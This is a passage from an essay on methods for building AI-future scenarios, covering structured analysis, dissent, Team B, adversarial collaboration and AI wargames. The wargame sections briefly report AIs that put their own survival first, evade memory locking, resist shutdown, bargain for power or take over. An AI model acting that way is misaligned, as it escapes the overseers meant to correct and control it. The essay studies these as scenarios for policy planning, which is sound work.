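In another experiment, run with Daniel Irwin and described in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) asked volunteers playing the part of analysts to judge the probabilities of three hypotheses before and after using ACH. Their probabilities were less coherent afterwards, and no more accurate than a control group's. Averages of several people's answers were more accurate before ACH than after it, and the difference grew with the number of people averaged. The volunteers also tended to treat two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as independent.

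Evidence in real intelligence work rarely comes with exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel gave 227 Canadian graduates six criminal cases that described evidence in words such as "likely" and graded informants for reliability. ACH again gave no advantage, this time on several tests of whether people's judgements were consistent with each other and with their own reading of the evidence.

The bias that ACH is meant to correct may also be less common than Heuer thought. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, found that most of 62 Dutch military analysts did not rely only on supporting evidence. In a separate test with 161 university students and staff, Heuer's layout did not reduce reliance on supporting evidence alone, but a table with the hypotheses in rows and the evidence in columns did. *Applying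 Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), published in the CIA's own journal, criticises the theory behind ACH because Heuer offered tricks for avoiding psychological bias but no account of errors in logic.

*Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* argues that agencies should stop assuming that a structured technique is better than nothing. For scenario builders, the experiments support using the table more narrowly, to help work out which observations would distinguish their scenarios, since ACH users were good at this. If they also want probabilities, they should ask several people for separate estimates and average them, rather than adding up the table's negative scores.

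### Assigned and sincere dissent

Other techniques rely on people arguing. In *devil's advocacy*, one person attacks the group's plan without having to offer an alternative. After Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel in 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to challenge its own assessments in this way. In *dialectical inquiry*, which the management researcher Richard Mason proposed in 1969, the group lists the assumptions behind its plan and reverses them. It then builds a second plan from the reversed assumptions and the same data, and debates the two. Applied to scenarios, devil's advocacy produces a list of weaknesses and dialectical inquiry produces a rival scenario.

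A *red team* takes an opponent's position and works out what that opponent would do or how it could defeat a plan. Red teams can also play live opponents in wargames. Just after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA set up a "Red Cell" to write provocative papers that departed from its usual analysis.

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an expert's unchallenged plan, but dialectical inquiry had no clear advantage over such a plan. Most of the experiments used students working on business cases or prediction tasks. Dialectical inquiry did better in a 1986 study of MBA student groups by David Schweiger and colleagues. Groups using either technique made better recommendations than groups that only sought consensus, and dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions. The consensus groups were happier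 with their decisions and more willing to work together again, which may help explain why organisations seldom keep up formal dissent for long.

In an experiment published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, and her colleagues compared sincere dissenters with people assigned to play devil's advocate in a group. They tried three versions of the assigned role, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion. Sincere dissent led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the three. In related work, Nemeth found that a devil's advocate can prompt people to think of more arguments for what they already believe.

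Schwenk's and Nemeth's findings are compatible, because an assigned critic can be better than no critic and still worse than someone who believes the criticism. It would therefore be better for Narayanan or Kapoor to write the "normal technology" scenario than for someone who co-wrote *AI 2027* to imagine being them. But a sincere dissenter also has a position to defend, and an organisation that wants a particular answer can get it by choosing dissenters who favour it.

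### Team A and Team B

In 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, complained that the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union's nuclear forces and asked for a competing estimate. William Colby, the CIA's director, refused. His successor, George H. W. Bush, approved one the next year. "Team A" consisted of the officials who were already writing the annual estimate of Soviet strategic forces. Outside experts formed three "B" panels, on air defence, missile accuracy and Soviet objectives. "Team B" usually refers to the panel on objectives.

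Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led Team B and helped to recruit its members, with the advisory board closely involved. The team acknowledged in its report that the organisers had deliberately picked people with a gloomier view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies had. Nobody set up a panel of experts who thought the threat was smaller than the CIA believed.

Team B concluded that Soviet leaders wanted superiority over the United States and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. It accused the CIA of counting weapons while assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. This criticism of the CIA's method was reasonable, since a country's intentions cannot be inferred from the number of missiles it owns. Team B's own reasoning about weapons was worse, as it expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and the actual number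 was about 235.

It also looked for a Soviet system that could detect submarines without using sound. It found no sign of one in service, but suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed one anyway. Heuer would have agreed that a lack of evidence does not rule out a well-hidden weapon. But if a search would miss a real system half the time, finding nothing still makes the system less likely to exist, because a search would always find nothing if there were no system. Similarly, a lack of public signs cannot refute a scenario such as *AI 2027*, in which an intelligence explosion takes place mostly out of public view, but it should never count in the scenario's favour.

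In 1989 the CIA reviewed its estimates from 1974 to 1986 and found that every year it had overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces. Team A's estimates were therefore already too high, and Team B pushed them in the wrong direction. Pipes continued to defend Team B's view of Soviet intentions, which is harder to check than bomber numbers.

The Senate's intelligence committee thought competitive analysis was a good idea, but concluded in 1978 that the choice of Team B's members had largely determined its findings. The debate was also uneven, because fairly junior CIA analysts faced prominent, much more senior outsiders. Newspapers reported Team B's findings before the end of 1976, and opponents of arms control used them for years afterwards.

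An editor recruiting adversarial authors for a set of AI scenarios could avoid most of these problems. If the main scenario is *AI 2027*, one critic should think it too fast and another too slow or too optimistic about control. Each camp should nominate its own author, because a sponsor who wants a certain answer may pick a weak opponent. The authors need similar standing, time and access to information. They should also commit to numbers, as Team B did with the Backfire, so that others can later check who was wrong.

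### *Global Trends*

The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates long-range analysis for the US intelligence agencies, took a less combative approach in *Global Trends*, a public report it began in 1997 and later issued every four years. For the 2021 edition, which looks ahead to 2040, its staff consulted academics, businesses, students and civil society groups in many countries but wrote all the scenarios themselves.

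They worked from the more certain to the less certain. They started with population, the environment, economics and technology, where they could project at least some trends with fair confidence. Next they considered how societies, states and the international system might respond. Finally they asked three questions that the trends left open: how severe the coming global problems would be, how states and other actors would deal with each other, and what governments would put first. Different answers produced five scenarios:

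| Scenario | The world in 2040 |
|---|---|
| Renaissance of Democracies | The US and its allies lead a revival of open societies |
| A World Adrift | International rules break down, and China takes advantage without dominating |
| Competitive Coexistence | The US and China trade with each other while competing for leadership |
| Separate Silos | Globalisation has broken down into self-sufficient blocs |
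| Tragedy and Mobilization | A food and climate catastrophe leads to radical global cooperation |

The first three scenarios assume that rivalry between the United States and China shapes the world, and they differ mainly in how it turns out. The last two drop that assumption. This structure is also useful for a set of AI scenarios, because it gives readers several versions of the future most of them expect and some futures in which that expectation is wrong. The council did not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

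In "Islands", a scenario in the January 2017 edition, a global pandemic in 2023 sharply reduces travel and slows trade. This was a striking success, though the date was three years late and a set with enough details will get some of them roughly right by luck. A government that had planned for "Islands" would still have been better prepared in 2020.

When one office writes every scenario, the method depends on that office being able to publish unwelcome ones. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced that she was closing the group that produced *Global Trends*. Her office said the draft of the next edition had violated professional standards and that the group had pursued a political agenda.

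### People worried and unworried about AI risk

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree design a study together to try to settle the question, or at least to agree on what would settle it. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, published one on AI risk in 2024. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presented the work in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

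The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. For eight weeks in April and May 2023 they read, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate contributed little to that small convergence. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

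Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. But the groups were not matched. Nine of the 11 sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The worried participants were all specialists, referred by the effective altruism community and by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median worried participant spent 31. The study therefore cannot separate a disagreement about AI from a disagreement between generalists and specialists about how to forecast.

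The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, the sceptic will move to 3.37%, and if it does not, to 0.41%. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the two estimates still average 1%, because nobody can expect in advance to be persuaded in a particular direction. The question is more useful the further apart the two estimates are.

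One of the best cruxes was whether an independent evaluator would find by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, so the groups would still disagree almost as much in 2030 as in 2023.

The sceptics and the worried group disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the example of human beings, a more intelligent species whose arrival wiped out large mammals on most continents. The groups' median probabilities were much closer for a wider range of harms over the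 next thousand years, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. This suggests that much of the dispute was about timing and about extinction in particular.

Such stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of researchers who had taken part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects. About 34% said that beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, often that each theory held under different conditions.

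### *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology"

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, held a two-day workshop where Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027*, Sayash Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini tried to find strong disagreements about the near future but, to their surprise, failed. Carlini then drafted a joint text with Larsen, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Kapoor and Narayanan, which Asterisk published as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

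The two camps agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that learn, adapt and work together at least as well as the best people and do almost everything faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the result will not be normal at all. In 2025 they expected AI to match experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but none of them would have been very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. Both camps support several policies, including independent audits, whistleblower protections and keeping AI away from autonomous control of critical systems.

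| Question | *AI 2027* authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| How could strong AGI arise? | Companies automate AI research, and progress then accelerates sharply | It needs feedback from use in the real world, which limits the pace |
| When? | Medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035, as of 2025 | Not soon; people will still outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
| What do benchmarks show? | Some are important evidence of how close automated research is | High scores say little about whether AI can do the job |
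| What would keep strong AGI safe? | Alignment, because other controls will probably fail | Alignment helps, but so will other controls |

The dispute is harder to settle when the two camps agree about the near future. If both expect AI systems to score highly on benchmarks and botch errands, seeing those results will hardly change the odds between them, just as borrowing for data centres did not change the odds in the table above. A newspaper that treats each new record as evidence for *AI 2027*, or each embarrassing mistake as evidence for its critics, is overlooking that both sides predicted these results.

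An observation is more useful when one side thinks it much less likely than the other does. Narayanan and Kapoor say their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which it designs better versions of itself. In their joint text, both sides thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, although the *AI 2027* side agreed "only barely". If companies automate all of AI research by the end of 2028, as Kokotajlo told the Senate they may well do, and progress does not accelerate, that would count against *AI 2027*. Faster progress while few people are using the new systems outside the laboratory would count against the view that strong AGI needs feedback from the real world.

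Even these tests need sharper definitions. A reader of the joint text asked what would follow if AI did 60% or 70% of the work in AI research but people still had to supply the new ideas. Research would speed up, so both camps could claim they were right. The authors promised to develop shared metrics for telling the two futures apart.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025, and it publishes regular updates to its timelines. This is valuable, but it is one camp assessing its own work. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains why they think a middle ground is hard to find. In March 2026, Predd, Baker and colleagues used *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* to try to move the wider argument towards goals that different camps might share, such as keeping people in meaningful control and preserving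 stability between rival powers.

Scenario builders could use both the agreement and the dispute. The two camps could write a shared opening for the years on which they agree, then separate scenarios from the point where their premises lead to different events. Each camp would write its own scenario and check that the other had described its premises fairly. Before publishing, they could also agree on how likely each indicator is under each scenario, while neither side knows which answer will suit it.

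## Wargames and role play as a source of scenarios

When two camps each write a scenario, each camp still decides what everyone in its own story does. In a wargame, different people play the governments, companies and AI systems, so no single writer controls the story. The players want different things, and nobody knows the ending in advance. Many wargames are about politics or economics and contain no war. Organisers of AI games often call them tabletop exercises.

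### How a game becomes a scenario

The designers first write a *starting state*, a description of the world on the day play begins. They give each player or team a *role* with its own aims and often some secret information. In each round the players choose their *moves*. A person or a set of rules then determines what those moves lead to, which is called *adjudication*, and the result is the situation for the next round. A notetaker records the moves, the reasons for them and the results, and this record is a rough scenario.

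Suppose a wargame begins just after an American company has built an AI system that programs better than anyone, and Chinese spies have copied it. The president orders soldiers to guard the company's data centres. The head of the company, who fears losing control of the company, announces the breakthrough on television before they arrive. The Chinese team had expected months to catch up in secret and must now decide what to do within days. Each move prompts the next, so the record of the game contains the order of events and their causes, which a table of drivers leaves out.

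Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped to run crisis games for American officials in the early 1960s, gave the classic argument for using opponents. People cannot list the things that would never occur to them, however careful or imaginative they are. An author trying to think of China's best reply may therefore miss one that a player would find, because the player knows more about China or just badly wants to win.

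Schelling's argument depends on the players having different blind spots. Wei Dai suggested ways Agent-4 in *AI 2027* could have kept its memory from being locked. Kokotajlo found them plausible but replied that nobody had tried them in his team's wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. So a move may be good even if no player tries it in 30 games.

Playing a role also affects people in ways that reading a story may not. A player who starts a nuclear war, unlike an author who writes about one, has to order it in front of colleagues. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of RAND's political-military games in the 1950s, describes how defence intellectuals felt the weight of decisions about nuclear weapons during the games and afterwards.

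### Who decides what works

In a *seminar game*, players discuss the situation and propose actions. A facilitator judges the consequences or reads the next part of a prepared story. This format can handle almost any idea, but it relies heavily on one person's quick judgement. In *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a player of two AI games wished for a simulation that responded accurately to creative strategies, because the game master only had time for improvised rulings.

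A *matrix game* makes the judgement more visible. A player names an action, its intended result and reasons it should succeed, and the other players can add reasons for or against. In a common version, the player then rolls two dice and needs a total of 7 or more, and the facilitator adds or subtracts 1 for each strong argument. With no adjustment, the action succeeds 58% of the time (21 of 36 possible rolls). Two strong arguments in favour raise this to 83%, and two against lower it to 28%. The dice also occasionally let an unlikely action succeed, which a facilitator deciding without them might never allow.

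In a *rule-based game*, written rules or a computer determine the outcome of each move. Outsiders can inspect and change the designers' assumptions, because they are in the rules. But players can only do what the rules provide for, and running the game can take up most of the available time. War Room, an online journal of the US Army War College, reports mixed results from the college's rule-based games about China. Some were so abstract that they became unrealistic, and the rules distracted students and instructors. In the 2026 academic year, a few seminars tried a simpler tabletop game that used language models to speed up adjudication.

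### RAND's Infinite Potential games

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of crisis simulations for policymakers, companies, academics and international partners. Its Infinite Potential series adapts the "Day After" method, which RAND used earlier in *Strategic Information Warfare* to take officials and telecommunications executives through an imaginary attack on information systems. When the series' first report appeared in October 2025, Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 games on nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play across all participants.

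*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes games that last two hours, need no preparation and have 10 to 16 players. In many games, the players act as the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on security, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. An expert briefs the players, who then discuss what to recommend. In a second turn, the crisis usually gets worse and they discuss it again. Notetakers record which questions the players needed to answer and which capabilities and plans they wished they had.

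The series includes *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). Another report in the series, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma and colleagues, 2026), covers economic disruption.

| Subject | Games | What the players faced | What they stressed |
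|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI in 12 months; then a US company says it has AGI and wants government support | Ways to check technical claims about AI |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles; a week later, uncontrolled AI agents prove responsible | Finding out quickly who or what is attacking |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-generated virus escapes and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups seek similar weapons | Biological surveillance and early warning |
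| Economic disruption (two scenarios) | 26 | Advanced AI severely disrupts the economy | Job losses that overwhelm existing safety nets |

In Two Moonshots, players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Predd and colleagues also found that people's advice depended on whether they thought the first country to develop AGI would gain a lasting advantage. A scenario writer could turn this into two branches, with a believable reason for each.

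The Robot Insurgency players faced a similar choice under more pressure. If China had launched the cyberattack, they considered it an act of war that called for pre-emptive action around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had launched it, they needed China's immediate help to lock down networks. They could hardly do both, so they looked for actions that made sense either way, such as strengthening cyberdefences and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

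But the second turn is the same whatever the players choose, because RAND writes both turns in advance. A group that advises the president to mobilise against China learns a week later that AI agents were responsible, and so does a group that asks China for help. In reality, the mobilisation might have started a war by then. The games can therefore show how people react to a scenario, but not what their decisions would lead to. The fixed second turn still suits the purpose of the series, which Girven describes as preparedness and not prediction, and it makes the groups easier to compare.

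The 26 economic games, held between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society, show how much a game's starting state can shape its results. The scenarios already contained a severe disruption, and even a player who expected AI to spread slowly would have had to accept that premise. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than society could handle. Sytsma and colleagues conclude that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. These warnings are useful evidence that experienced people think governments are unprepared for such a disruption, but they shouldn't be counted as 26 separate pieces of evidence that it will happen.

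The players were also less varied than the list of invited departments suggests. RAND invited officials from departments including Defense, State and the Treasury, but Smith and colleagues report that 33 of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. In the third game, nine of the 12 were junior analysts. They may know a lot about AI, but they have not advised a president during a real emergency.

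### Starting in April 2027

Players have much more influence over events in the AI Futures Project's exercise. It takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. When the project described it on the *AI 2027* website, the exercise had been run more than 30 times, and participants had included congressional staff, journalists and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Play begins in April 2027 of the AI Futures Project's own scenario. An American company has just built an AI that programs better than any person, China has stolen a copy, and AI is speeding up research in both countries. The project chose this date because it was the last point in the story that felt "anywhere close to a robust prediction". It thought major government intervention was unlikely before then, and did not expect any company's security to stop China from stealing its AI in the near future.

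Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, played the AI in one run. In his account, *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, each 30-minute round covers a few months, during which the AI improves at the pace forecast by *AI 2027*. A dice roll determines the AI's values, and Adler's roll produced an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if forced to choose. He pointed out that he could not plan like a superintelligence, so his strategies were probably worse than a real one's would be.

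Most games end with superintelligence, but the routes differ. In some, governments notice too late and the leading company takes power. The AI may follow human intentions or pursue its own goals. Cyberattacks happen every time, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have ended in a third world war. Players have also made moves that few authors would think of. In one game, the AIs had goals of their own and refused to build superintelligent successors because they did not expect to control them. In another, an American AI stopped improving AI until its company gave power to people the AI trusted.

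These stories differ widely, and the refusals even challenge the assumption that AI will keep building better AI. But the game starts after AI has already sped up research, so no group can discover during play that the training data ran out in 2026. If the organisers have fixed the pace of progress, players also can't find the bottleneck that Steve Newman expects. Most of the endings are therefore branches of *AI 2027*, and a hundred more games would mainly add more branches.

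Changing the starting state can have a large effect even when the pace stays the same. In one variant a player described, modelled on the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", an unusually competent US government worried about AI led an agreement to pause, and people won easily. In another, China's government was the competent and worried one, and the AIs won easily. China had little to offer a leading country that did not care about the danger, and only about nine months to bargain before superintelligence. Each variant was played only once, and Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly. Still, a reader who had seen only the first variant might have become far too confident that a pause would work.

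Games run by different organisers may share premises. Contrary Research runs a game for five teams in which an AI game master narrates the results, but its world is also inspired by *AI 2027*. RAND's scenarios are more independent, although the AI Futures Project thanks Matt Chessen, who co-wrote two of RAND's reports, for reviewing *AI 2027*.

### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is older than either series. It began in 2018 as a free-form scenario exercise and became a stricter tabletop game in 2019. Players play the United States, China and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build radically transformative AI. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) explains the reasoning behind the game. Avin argues that fiction tends towards extremes and robots because it has to entertain. Specialists write more careful accounts, but their predictions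 tend to fare poorly, partly because each discipline covers only part of the problem. Avin considers role plays among the most promising tools, provided that they are realistic, combine disciplines and use data.

The designers had held about 30 events by 2020. A specialist in expert elicitation later questioned the three senior facilitators about 43 games they had run since September 2020. The facilitators recalled that players made many international agreements but found them hard to keep, and that unexpected crises changed the course of AI development. They also recalled that cybersecurity mattered repeatedly and that races between developers made the game world less stable.

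A facilitator who has watched 43 groups struggle with the same treaty may well notice a weakness that a single author would miss. But the facilitators also designed the game and decided many of the results, so their memories are not independent evidence about the world. The race between players is hardly a finding, since the rules gave them rival organisations and a prize to compete for. The difficulty of keeping agreements is more informative, because players who wanted to cooperate were free to try.

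### Why counting endings does not give a probability

Suppose 27 of 30 games end in superintelligence. That looks like a 90% chance, but it applies only if the starting state is right. The full calculation is

P(ending) = P(ending given the premises) × P(premises) + P(ending given other premises) × P(other premises).

A reader who gives the premises a 25% chance gets 0.9 × 0.25 = 22.5% from the first term. The games provide no information about the second term, which could be anything from 0 to 75%, so the total could be anything from 22.5% to 97.5%.

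How often an event happens in a wargame depends partly on who runs the game. Suppose players try to steal a rival's AI in eight games out of ten. A facilitator who thinks companies have poor security lets 90% of these attempts succeed, so a theft takes place in 72% of all games. A facilitator who thinks security is good lets 25% succeed, so a theft takes place in only 20%. Running another hundred games with the same facilitator would measure that person's opinion more precisely without making it more accurate.

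The players are not a random sample either. People who accept an invitation to a game about AGI probably take AGI more seriously than most officials do, and they often know each other's arguments. Using dice does not correct for this, because the designers set the odds. If they give an AI bad values on two of a die's six faces, it will have bad values in about a third of the games.

Controllers can also reject a result they do not like. In the summer of 2002 the US military's Joint Forces Command held Millennium Challenge, a $250 million exercise that had about 13,500 participants and combined computer simulation with live troops. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy, a fictional country in the Persian Gulf. He expected the Americans to intercept his radio messages, so he sent orders by motorcycle. When the American fleet came close, he attacked first with cruise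 missiles and swarms of small boats, and sank 16 ships in the simulation.

The controllers refloated the ships and continued. They later made Van Riper's forces switch on their air-defence radars so that the Americans could find and destroy the radars, and barred his forces from shooting at aircraft bringing in troops. Van Riper gave up his command partway through in protest. The controllers had a reasonable motive for the restart, since thousands of live troops were available for only a few weeks and had other things to test. But the command later conceded in its report that the restrictions had eventually scripted an American victory. The victory therefore provided no evidence about the plan. The earlier sinking of the fleet was the kind of surprise that the game could contribute to a scenario set.

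### Language models as players

Human players are expensive and hard to gather in one room, so researchers have begun to use language models instead. *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, compares people and an AI in the role of the US National Security Council during a crisis over Taiwan. In the game, held on 23 December 2024, the people consistently escalated and showed they were willing to confront China, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit confrontation. As the crisis developed, the people turned their attention from immediate provocations to larger strategic concerns, but the AI kept almost the same priorities throughout.

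Language models can also play aggressively. In a larger comparison published in 2024, Max Lamparth and other researchers compared models with 214 national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but were sometimes more aggressive, and their choices differed from one model to another. When a model acted out a discussion within a team, the members were implausibly harmonious. Telling it that all the players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference. That is a serious weakness in a tool for generating scenarios, because the roles are supposed to make the players disagree. The models were older than today's, so the experiment is worth repeating.

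Newer projects mix people and AI. *Lessons from Human-AI Teaming*, in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, covers Snow Globe, a system in which language models play open-ended games with or against people. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) covers a November 2025 game in which defence attachés from NATO countries faced an AI opponent in an Arctic crisis. The institute wanted to know whether an ordinary AI system, with a little extra prompting and some measures of national priorities, could act like a state with a consistent strategy. Consistency helps more when the AI plays a single government than when it is supposed to represent a cabinet whose members disagree.

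One clear advantage of models is that they can play the same game a thousand times with a single change to the starting state. Designers could use this to find out which changes matter before asking people to play. The results would still reflect one model's habits and the rules it was given, so their frequencies would be no closer to probabilities than those of human games.

### Varying the starting state and the rules

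To get rival scenarios from games, designers have to vary the things that players cannot change. They could take starting states from different parts of a scenario set and give each one rules to match:

| Starting state | Rule about AI progress |
|---|---|
| AI has largely automated AI research | Capability rises quickly every round |
| Useful training data has run out | More computing power achieves little until somebody makes a scientific breakthrough |
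| AI is very capable but few organisations use it | Each new use takes several rounds to spread |
| Anyone can obtain a powerful open model | Every team can use it, including criminals |

Two facilitators, one from each camp in the dispute over *AI 2027*, could each run all four starting states with two different groups. That makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 games, far fewer than the 52 RAND had run by late 2025. At two hours per game, as in RAND's format, they would take 32 hours. With only one group for each pairing of facilitator and starting state, nobody could tell whether a different ending came from the facilitator or from the players.

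If two groups with the same facilitator and starting state reach different endings, their choices are a likely cause, and the endings can become branches. If the endings consistently change with the facilitator, the facilitators probably disagree about how the world works. The builder should then write rival scenarios and state the disputed rule in each. To make that rule easier to identify, facilitators should write down their main rules before play and explain any ruling that departs from them. If they restart a game, they should keep the original result as a separate scenario.

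Different players may notice different problems as well. *AGI Animals Wargame* describes a game that 19 leaders of the animal movement played in Warsaw in September 2025. They found that conflicts between great powers and threats to the food supply repeatedly pushed animal welfare aside, and that mass campaigns struggled against political crackdowns. A committee of American security officials probably would not have examined either problem.

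Games also need to cover different lengths of time. RAND's crises unfold within days or weeks, and the AI Futures Project's game covers months, so slow changes have little time to matter in either. *Utopia or Oblivion?*, by Gartenstein-Ross and Urban, describes a 2021 game held by Canada's defence department and Johns Hopkins University that jumped forward ten years partway through. An AI game could use a similar jump to test Narayanan and Kapoor's view, with rules for how businesses, laws and habits change during the skipped years. Players would then have to deal with the effects of a policy they had chosen a decade earlier in the game.

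## Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

Planners have to decide how much attention each scenario deserves, but they cannot get the probability of superintelligence by counting how many wargames end in it. Some scenario builders publish a probability for each scenario. Others refuse, because they think nobody knows enough or because readers would ignore all but the most likely scenario. Climate scientists argued over this in 2001. AI forecasters have since run into the more basic problem that survey percentages can look like probabilities but measure something else.

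### What the probability belongs to

A detailed story has almost no chance of coming true as written. *AI 2027* describes a company called OpenBrain locking the memory of a system called Agent-4, which won't happen even if AI does start to automate its own research in 2027. People who ask how likely *AI 2027* is usually want to know the chance of something like it. A probability therefore has to apply to a scenario class, meaning all the futures that resemble one scenario more than any other in the set.

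The distance used earlier to select scenarios can make "resemble" exact. If the set contains the scenarios s₁, s₂ and so on, the class of scenario *i* is

Cᵢ = {x : d(x, sᵢ) < d(x, sⱼ) for every j ≠ i},

where x is any possible future. With a rule for ties, every future falls into exactly one class. The classes then cover everything without overlapping, so their probabilities add up to 100%.

A class can contain futures that its title does not suggest. The "unused ability" future described earlier has the highest capability score, but it belongs to the "Slow Burn" class because it is closer to that scenario than to any other in the UK government's 2026 set. Giving the class a 30% probability would therefore not mean that slow AI progress has a 30% probability. If capability counted four times as much as the other drivers, the same future would move to the class of "Take-Off", the scenario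 with uncontrolled AI. Builders who publish probabilities should therefore also publish the rule they use to assign futures to classes.

People who assign probabilities to scenarios may also want a "none of these" class. A nuclear war that ended AI research would be slightly closer to one of the UK's scenarios than to the others, but reading that scenario would not help anyone prepare for the war.

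Many published scenarios are only loose descriptions, with no boundaries at all. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures and a set with three scenarios. AI automates its own research in 40 of the futures, the great powers sign a treaty in 30, and progress stalls in 25. These add up to 95%, so the set seems to cover nearly everything. But 15 futures contain both automated research and a treaty, and the sum counts them twice. The set really covers 80 futures and leaves out 20. Proper classes would look like this:

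| Class | Futures out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Automated research, no treaty | 25 |
| Automated research and a treaty | 15 |
| Treaty, no automated research, no stall | 15 |
| Progress stalls | 25 |
| None of these | 20 |

Both mistakes distort expected-value calculations. If a disaster costs $100 billion in each of the 20 omitted futures and nothing in the others, the expected cost is $20 billion, but a planner using the three original scenarios would calculate zero. If a benefit of $100 billion occurs only in futures with both automation and a treaty, its expected value is $15 billion, but a planner who counted it under both scenarios would get $30 billion. Scaling up the three probabilities so that they total 100% instead of 95% would not correct either error.

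Even when the classes are properly defined, splitting one in two can raise the total probability people assign to it, as support theory predicts. It is therefore safer to settle the classes before asking anyone for probabilities.

### Reasons to leave them out

Hobbs and colleagues call the OECD's four AI trajectories "scenario classes" but decline to give them probabilities, because the future of AI is too uncertain. The experts they consulted had little confidence that they could predict the rate of progress even as far as 2030, and the team concluded that the evidence was too weak to discount any of the four. Treating all four as plausible is itself a rough judgement of probability, because it implies that none is extremely unlikely. It identifies which futures are worth considering without ranking them.

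The UK Government Office for Science treats probabilities as outside the scope of its work and says its scenarios are not mutually exclusive. It would therefore have to redefine them as non-overlapping classes before their probabilities could add up to 100%.

Publishing probabilities can also defeat the purpose of presenting several scenarios. If four scenarios carry 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%, a busy minister may read only the first, even though by these figures it has a 55% chance of being wrong. Such figures also imply more knowledge than anyone has. Few people could explain why a scenario deserves 15% rather than 10%, but the difference will still affect any calculation that uses the figures.

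Some probabilities depend on what the reader does. A government that could sign a treaty influences the chance of one, so it cannot treat that chance as a fact about the outside world, as it could the chance of an earthquake. Scenario builders can deal with this by giving conditional probabilities, such as the probability of each class of scenario if the government adopts no new policy.

The main argument for giving probabilities is that readers will use them anyway. An official who has to divide a budget among four scenarios needs some weights, and without guidance may give each scenario 25%. The result then depends on how the author happened to divide the future into scenarios. In RAND's table of expert opinion, weighting each row equally would make a paradigm shift twice as likely as continued scaling because it has two rows and continued scaling has one, though RAND never claimed it was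 more likely. Other readers may give the most weight to the story they remember best, which is little better.

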